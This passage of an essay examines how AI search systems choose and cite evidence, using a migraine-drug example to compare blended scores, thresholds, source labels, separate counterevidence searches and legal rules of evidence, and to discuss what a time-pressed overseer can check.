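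Readers may not judge the quality of cited sources themselves. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant association between which responses users preferred and the quality of the news sources those responses cited. Some cited pages may also be written by AI. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of more than 19,000 cited pages as AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes.

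Some omissions are visible only across many answers. Einarsson and colleagues found that none of their system's answers from the open web cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Someone reading a single answer would have had no reason to notice, since many good answers don't cite RÚV.

### An overseer with ten minutes

An overseer may have very little time to check evidence. Effort counts against relevance in Sperber and Wilson's theory, and *Relevance and Effort* (Yilmaz et al., 2014) found that it matters in much the same way to people using search engines. Assessors who judge relevance will work through a long document to find the part that answers the query, but ordinary users often give up if they don't find it quickly. A document that assessors judge relevant can therefore be of little use to users.

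Suppose the pharmacist has ten minutes. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected contained about 13 claims each. If opening a page, finding the right passage and reading it takes two minutes, the pharmacist can check five claims. If exactly one of the 13 is unsupported and the pharmacist picks five at random, the chance of finding it is 5/13, or 38%. If the system displays the supporting sentence beside each claim and a check takes 30 seconds, the pharmacist can check all 13 in six and a half minutes.

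It is better for a system to keep a demanding source and make it easier to check, for example by showing the row of the results table that contains the finding, than to choose whichever sources are already easiest to check. Choosing the easiest sources would favour the seller's page over the trial report, and repeat the bias toward smooth writing that may come from selecting sources by their utility to the model.

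A short quotation can mislead an overseer even when it is exact. For example, a trial report might say "Patients who took the drug had fewer migraine days after twelve weeks", then report the same improvement in the placebo group in the next sentence. A program can confirm that the first sentence is quoted exactly, but an overseer who sees only that sentence might conclude that the drug works. A system should therefore probably display the surrounding paragraph.

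The pharmacist also shouldn't spend the whole ten minutes checking that sources support the answer's claims. If the decision is whether to stock the drug, whether it works matters far more than whether it is a tablet. The pharmacist should probably confirm the two or three claims that the decision depends on, then look up who funded the study and whether it has been retracted, and use the remaining time for one search for evidence against the drug. That search is more useful than checking another citation, because a single trial report could overturn the answer.

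### Quotations, accuracy and trust

Quoted evidence has a fairly long history in research on oversight. *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to accompany its answers with exact quotations from web pages. On a set of real Google queries, people judged its answers plausible and supported by the quotation 80% of the time. This figure measures whether the evidence supports the answer, and Menick and colleagues warned that a supported claim can still be false.

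In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured whether quotations help people reach the right answer. Human judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. Two models that could read it argued for opposite answers, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

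Debate deals with part of the fourth question, because each side has a reason to quote whatever the other leaves out. The setting was favourable, though, because the story contained all the evidence and no one had to ask whether it was a reliable source. In the migraine example, a debater could quote the seller's page exactly, and the opponent could answer with the trial report only if somebody had retrieved it.

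Later studies of ordinary citations are less encouraging. In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 people in the United States read answers taken from Google's AI Overviews and rated how much they trusted them. Adding reference links raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer. The gain was the same whether the links were valid, broken or invented, and it was larger among people with less education.

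In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions. Some saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. For part of the group, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

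Participants checked the citations on only 9.77% of the answers that had any, and hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. They probably read the cited pages even less often. People who checked also trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people check when they already have doubts, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have caused the doubts.

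In that experiment, the researchers got an answer from ChatGPT and then searched Google for pages related to it. Even the relevant citations therefore played no part in producing the answers, so none was faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense. Participants had no way to tell this, and the citations still increased their trust.

Neither study measured whether citations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if invented links raise trust as much as real ones, the extra trust can't depend on the evidence. In the health audit, answers with citations were no more accurate than answers without them, so the presence of citations didn't indicate accuracy. Citations may therefore mislead an overseer who doesn't check the sources, though they help one who does.

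### Search logs and rejected passages

An overseer needs more than a system's citations to know what the system left out. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval, and refers to earlier work that distinguishes the pages a model seems to have visited from those it cites. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues analysed, every platform cited fewer than half of the URLs it received.

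A search log could contain the queries, the results in order, the passages that reached the model, those that the system rejected, and the reason for each rejection. For the migraine question, a short version might look like this:

| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Query | The drug's name, "migraine days" |
| Passages given to the model | A, B, F |
| Next in rank, not shown | C, a large registered trial; no room |
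| Other queries | None |

The pharmacist could read this log in under a minute and would see that the system had left out a large trial in favour of a news story. The log does not list the retraction notice, because the system never retrieved it. But the last row shows that the system never searched for a retraction, so the pharmacist could run that search. A log can therefore show a gap in a search even though it can't supply what is missing. It also helps a reader judge what an empty result means, as Wilson wanted bibliographers' specifications to do.

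If the system logs each page as the model received it, an overseer can check a claim against the right version. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category, mostly because the claims were weather forecasts and the pages had changed before the crawler reached them. An overseer can also use the log to identify some unfaithful citations, since a page can't be the source of an answer the model wrote before retrieving it. But the log can't show that a citation is faithful, because a model may receive a page and ignore it.

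The recorded reasons for rejecting passages deserve some caution. If a rule rejects everything ranked below fifth place, anyone can verify the reason for a rejection. But when a model explains why it rejected a trial report, the explanation may be another rationalisation. If the explanation is that the trial was too small, the overseer can at least look up the number of patients.

The main practical obstacle is length. A research agent that makes 150 tool calls could produce a log that takes hours to read, so an overseer with ten minutes would need a selection from it. A useful selection would start with the rejected passages that give a different answer, followed by any that cast doubt on a source the answer relies on. The trial report would then come near the top, as would the retraction notice if any search had returned it. Sorting the rejected passages by similarity to the question would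 be less useful because it would put more rewrites of the seller's page at the top.

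## How the criteria can be combined

A search log that puts the trial report and the retraction notice at the top helps an overseer who doubts the answer, but it would be better if the reader model had both passages before writing its answer. Ranking by similarity to the question leaves both out, and keeping only passages that answer the question still leaves out the notice, so some builders combine several criteria. They can merge the criteria into one score, apply them as a series of tests, pass them to the model as labels, or run a separate search for each.

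### One blended score

The case for a blended score is simple:

1. Topic, source reliability and several other properties all affect how much a passage is worth.
2. The model has room for only a few passages, so the system has to put them in a single order.
3. A passage that is weak on one criterion can make up for it on another.
4. The best order is therefore by a weighted combination, with weights that builders set by testing.

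Suppose that someone rates the reliability of the six passages about the migraine drug, and the system multiplies each rating by the passage's similarity to the question:

| Passage | Similarity | Reliability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, large registered trial | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| A, encyclopedia entry | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| E, methods paper | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| F, news story rewriting B | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
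| D, retraction notice | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| B, seller's page | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With room for three documents, the model now receives C, A and E, and should answer that the drug probably doesn't work. This set is much better than A, B and F. Ranking by reliability alone would have chosen C, D and E, but only because this corpus is so small. In a real corpus, it would return the most reliable documents regardless of subject.

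The retraction notice is still fifth. Even a reliability of 1.00 would raise its product only to 0.20, below the news story's, because the first search scored it so low. In a large corpus, the system may never reweight a low-scoring passage at all. The source-prior reranker of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon reranks three times as many passages as it shows, so a system that shows five would rerank 15. If 15 rewrites of the seller's page matched the question better than the trial report did, the system would exclude the report before taking its reliability into account.

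Premise 3 is the one to doubt. A reliable source doesn't make up for having nothing to do with the question, and a close match doesn't make up for a source that praises everything it sells. Multiplication limits such trades, because a factor near zero pulls down the whole product. Addition allows them. LeVine and Varjavand (2025), in *Relevance Isn't All You Need*, have a language model give each passage up to 10 points for relevance and up to 5 each for depth, diversity of perspectives, clarity, authoritativeness and recency. The score is

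relevance + 0.5 × (sum of the other five)

A passage that gets 10 for relevance and zero on every other criterion scores 10 overall, while one that gets 4 for relevance and full marks on the others scores 16.5.

Neither formula helps with the retraction notice, because the notice's value depends on the seller's page rather than on similarity to the question. A formula could include a term for the other passages, as maximal marginal relevance does, but that term would have to measure whether one passage undermines another, which is much harder to compute than whether they are similar.

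LeVine and Varjavand tested their score on 107 questions about 13 AI research papers, which were mixed with 410 others. Two rerankers that scored passages only on relevance gave the model more on-topic passages than no reranking did, but made its answers worse. The blended score improved both the passages and the answers. A slower version, in which the model first chose criteria and weights to suit the question, did best. These results are reasonable evidence against ranking by relevance alone, but weaker evidence about source reliability, because every document was a research paper and none was promotional. The weights of 0.5 were also a first guess, which LeVine and Varjavand left for others to tune.

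### Tests applied in order

A builder who distrusts such trades can use thresholds instead:

1. Some faults disqualify a passage whatever its other merits.
2. People can understand and check a pass mark more easily than a weight.
3. The system can measure each criterion well enough to know which passages fail.
4. It should therefore remove the failures, one criterion at a time, and rank what remains.

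Premise 2 makes thresholds attractive to an overseer, but the order of the tests can change the result if one of them keeps a fixed number of passages. Suppose the system keeps the three passages most similar to the question and then requires a reliability of at least 0.50. The first step keeps A, B and F, and the second removes B and F, so the model gets only A, an encyclopedia entry. If the reliability test comes first, A, C, D and E pass, and the model gets the three most similar of those, A, C and E.

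Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Two passages on either side of a pass mark may hardly differ, and most ratings of sources are rough. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, argue that discarding documents with low credibility ratings loses useful information. On six datasets, their model, which received every document labelled with its rating, did better than other models did when low-rated documents were discarded. But their model had also had special training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from keeping the documents.

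Pan and colleagues sort documents into three levels of relevance, lower the level of older documents where timeliness matters, and then rate each document at the lower of its relevance level and its source's level. This works well for the seller's page, which gets a low rating because of its source even though it closely matches the question. But the method would also give the retraction notice a low rating, because the notice doesn't resemble the question. A filter would then drop it, and a model that treated the rating as a judgment of credibility would discount an official statement by a journal.

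Thresholds should exclude evidence only for faults that anyone can verify, such as retraction or exact duplication. When a study is retracted, the system should remove it but keep the retraction notice, because the seller's page will still cite the study.

Thresholds can also cause errors after retrieval. In the system that *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* examines, a 9-billion-parameter model judged claims, and a program then checked each verdict against fixed rules. One rule required at least one passage that the model itself had marked as favouring the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If a verdict failed, the program changed it to "not enough information". In one set of tests, the system gave that label to 34 claims that the reference evidence settled. The model had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them, but it declined to decide on 15, and the rules overturned its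 verdict on the other 18.

Some of the overturned verdicts were wrong. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that a passage refuted the claim but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because of this mismatch, the rule replaced the wrong answer with no answer. On real-world claims, though, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%, so they must have removed too many correct verdicts.

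### Labels for the reader model

Labels leave the weighing to the model that reads the passages. The argument is:

1. How much weight a source deserves depends on what it says, as when a seller admits that a drug fails, and a fixed score can't allow for that.
2. The reader model can compare what each passage says with who says it, and with the other passages.
3. The model will use the labels sensibly.
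4. The system should therefore tell the model what it knows about each source and let the model decide.

Experiments have mostly gone against premise 3. Pan and colleagues gave models news quiz questions with documents of which three quarters were fake, and labelled the fake ones as low in credibility and the real ones as high:

| Model | No labels | Labels | Labels, after training to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
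| Llama 2, 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral, 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 43.0% | 27.9% | (not trained) |

Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. Without training, the labels helped the small models a little and made the largest one much worse. The training used about 15,000 examples, with explanations that referred to the labels. Those labels reflected only how well a document matched the question, but the trained models also used labels about source reliability. Part of the gain came from practice at answering from documents. A 7B Llama trained on similar material without labels scored 38.3% when given labels.

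These models are old, and some recent ones use a source's track record very well when they have it. But a model that follows labels also follows wrong ones. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" labels on evidence without changing its text or the source names. They think the text should decide the verdict, while the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence. Confidence and requests for evidence nearly always changed in the intended direction, but small Qwen3 models also changed 4% to 23% of their confident verdicts, and a model trained for fact-checking changed up to 50%.

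This standard is too strict when sources conflict. If a trial's results contradict a seller's claims about a drug and the sources differ only in their labels, exchanging the labels should reverse the answer. Su and colleagues accept that other standards are defensible. Their more troubling result is that about three quarters of one model's reversals between "supports" and "refutes" happened when the exchange lowered the labels of all the trusted sources. Lower labels can justify less confidence, or no answer, but hardly the opposite answer.

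Putting the standard in the prompt made verdicts change more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. Most of the extra changes were refusals to decide, which the prompt also encouraged when all the evidence came from low-rated sources. Training on both versions of each claim lowered the rate from 8.9% to 7.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model and had no detectable effect in an 8-billion-parameter model.

A builder can also apply the ratings inside the model. Adila and colleagues scaled the attention a model gives each document by the document's estimated credibility. For Gemma 7B, this raised accuracy on HotpotQA by about 10 points, whereas labels lowered it. On Natural Questions, labels raised accuracy from 42.7% to 73.8%, while scaling raised it only to 45.6%. Neither method is reliably better, and scaling brings back the fixed weight that labels were supposed to avoid.

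Labeling passages with facts instead of ratings would probably help, for example "written by the drug's seller" or "cites a study that the journal has retracted". The model could then reason about what the fact implies for this claim, and an overseer could check whether the label is true. But somebody has to find the retraction before the system can put it on a label.

### Separate searches

The remaining design goes looking for such facts:

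1. Whether the drug works, what suggests that it doesn't, and whether the sources deserve trust are different questions.
2. A search returns passages that resemble its query, so one query can't serve all three.
3. Once the system has a draft answer and its sources, it can write the other queries.
4. The reader model will change the answer if the new evidence calls for it.
5. The system should therefore search for each separately, and reserve room for what each search finds.

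In the migraine example, the first search returns A, B and F, and the draft answer is that the drug works. A second search, for evidence that the drug is no better than a placebo, should put the trial report at or near the top. A third search, using the seller's page's reference for its study, would find both the study and the retraction notice. The notice's similarity to the original question was 0.20, but to this query it might be 0.90. A lookup in a database of retractions wouldn't need a similarity score.

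If each search fills one place, the model receives B, D and C. With the probabilities used earlier, these three together would leave a doctor's estimate at 10%. The blended score selects C, A and E, which would also lead to the right answer but would not help the doctor explain what was wrong with the figure to a patient who had read the seller's page.

*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) tested a simple version of a second search on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The system drafts an answer, searches again with the draft added to the question, and lets the model keep or revise the draft. A program rejects any revision that has no basis in the quoted evidence. When the system drafted "Collin Roesler" as the winner of an oceanography award in 2018, the second search found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet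 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. With Claude, the second stage improved 180 results and harmed 8.

Adding the draft to the query may not be what helped. In a smaller test on 300 questions, variants that repeated the original question or just had the model reconsider did about as well. The method may also suit names and dates better than the migraine question. Adding a wrong year to a query can turn up a page that corrects it, but adding "the drug halves migraine days" would mostly turn up more copies of the seller's page, so a search for counterevidence has to describe the answer that the system did not give.

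Premise 4 is the weak point, because finding evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two search agents about 25 questions that each had previously answered incorrectly. The agents often didn't open a page with the correct answer, even when the researchers put it first in the search results. Placing the decisive passage in the model's input, instead of a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of attempts and gave no answer, even with the passage in its input.

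A draft answer can itself make the final answer worse. In a larger experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron passages that contained the correct answer. It was 16.1 points less accurate when the conversation already included its own wrong answer, stated confidently. A system could avoid both problems by giving the passages from every search to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the draft.

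*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* gives a stronger reason for doubt. When the collections were small and built from the reference evidence, a single search found everything needed for 226 of 228 claims. Further searches could add almost nothing, yet they required two to nine times as many model calls. With the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate procedures made up the loss.

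Those procedures mostly looked for missing facts, not for counterevidence or the standing of a source. Several also chose the final passages by how well they matched the original claim, regardless of how the system had found them. Such a system would find the retraction notice and then discard it, which is why premise 5 reserves a place for each search. These limitations don't fully explain the lack of clear gains, though, because an agent that chose its own final passages showed no clear gain either.

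### Three questions in the law of evidence

When American federal courts decide what a jury should hear, they treat relevance, admission and weight as separate questions. The U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011) counts evidence as relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. This test is close to Patrick Wilson's notion of support, and the bar is deliberately low. The official notes quote the remark "A brick is not a wall", meaning that one piece of evidence doesn't have to prove the case.

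Rule 403 then lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by a danger such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury, wasting time or needless repetition. Whoever decides the facts, often a jury, weighs what remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* likewise discusses the conditions for receiving evidence separately from its strength once received.

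This scheme handles the six passages well. The retraction notice is relevant because evidence can bear on a fact about other evidence. The notes also recognise evidence whose value depends on a further fact. For example, a spoken warning shows that someone knew of a danger only if that person heard it. Similarly, the retraction notice matters only if the seller relied on the retracted study. A judge could exclude the news story because it repeats other evidence, but not because of a low total score. The seller's page would probably be admitted, and its author's motives would affect its weight.

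In the notes, the counterpart to a label is an instruction limiting how the jury may use evidence. A judge should consider whether such an instruction would be effective before excluding prejudicial evidence. The experiments with labels suggest that builders should likewise consider whether a label would be effective with their models before excluding material.

A low bar for relevance works in court because the parties have already chosen what to bring, but an AI system has to select the evidence itself. Thousands of passages in a corpus might pass Rule 401, and the system can show perhaps five, so it needs a way to rank them, which the rule doesn't provide. A search for counterevidence imitates the opposing party, but if the same model runs both this search and the original one, it may overlook the same things in each.

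A model also can't cross-examine. A lawyer could ask the seller's witness who paid for the study, whether the patients knew what they were taking, and whether the journal still stands by it, and the witness would have to answer under oath. A model can search for the answers, but it can't make a web page supply what it leaves out. Letting the fact-finder decide how much weight to give evidence is therefore riskier when the fact-finder is a model, unless the system has already looked into the sources.

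### Trivia, medicine and policy

A system could combine these designs by running separate searches, ranking the results of each with a blended score, removing exact duplicates, and labeling what is left. How many of these steps are worthwhile depends on the question.

For trivia, one search is usually enough. Huang and Deng's method needed three or four searches and an extra call to the model for every question, and with Claude it produced a net gain of one correct answer per 25 questions. That gain may justify the extra work in a quiz, but hardly in settling an argument about a film. Source ratings can safely remain part of a score for trivia, because few people dispute which reference works get dates right.

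A medical question justifies separate searches, with at least one for opposing trials and one for retractions, because a wrong answer could do harm and the facts that undermine a study are often in documents that don't mention the disease. A blended score is a poor final step because it could drop a retraction notice that one of these searches found. Thresholds are suitable for excluding sources with verifiable faults, as long as the system reports what it removed and why.

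On a contested policy question, such as whether a country should join the European Union, people also disagree about which sources to trust. A reliability weight would rely on somebody's ranking of newspapers, which voters wouldn't see. Labelling documents with who published or funded them and searching separately for each side's best case are easier to defend. The factual parts of the question, such as how membership would change fishing quotas, still need ordinary evidence. Extra searching may help more here than with trivia. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites an earlier study in which a search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims drawn from Wikipedia.

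When only distrusted sources are available, what a system should do depends on who receives the verdict. Su and colleagues suggest that withholding a verdict may be acceptable if doubtful claims go to human fact-checkers. If the system publishes its verdicts directly, or if outsiders can tamper with the labels, they think the labels should not influence the verdict.

This requires the system to classify each question. The slower version of LeVine and Varjavand's reranker similarly chooses criteria for each query, and it writes them out in a prompt that people can inspect and change. It could still misclassify a question, since a medical question such as "Does this drug reduce migraine days?" can be as short as a trivia question. When in doubt, a system should probably treat a question as medical, because mistaking trivia for medicine wastes a few searches, while the opposite mistake could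 leave a patient with the drug seller's figure.
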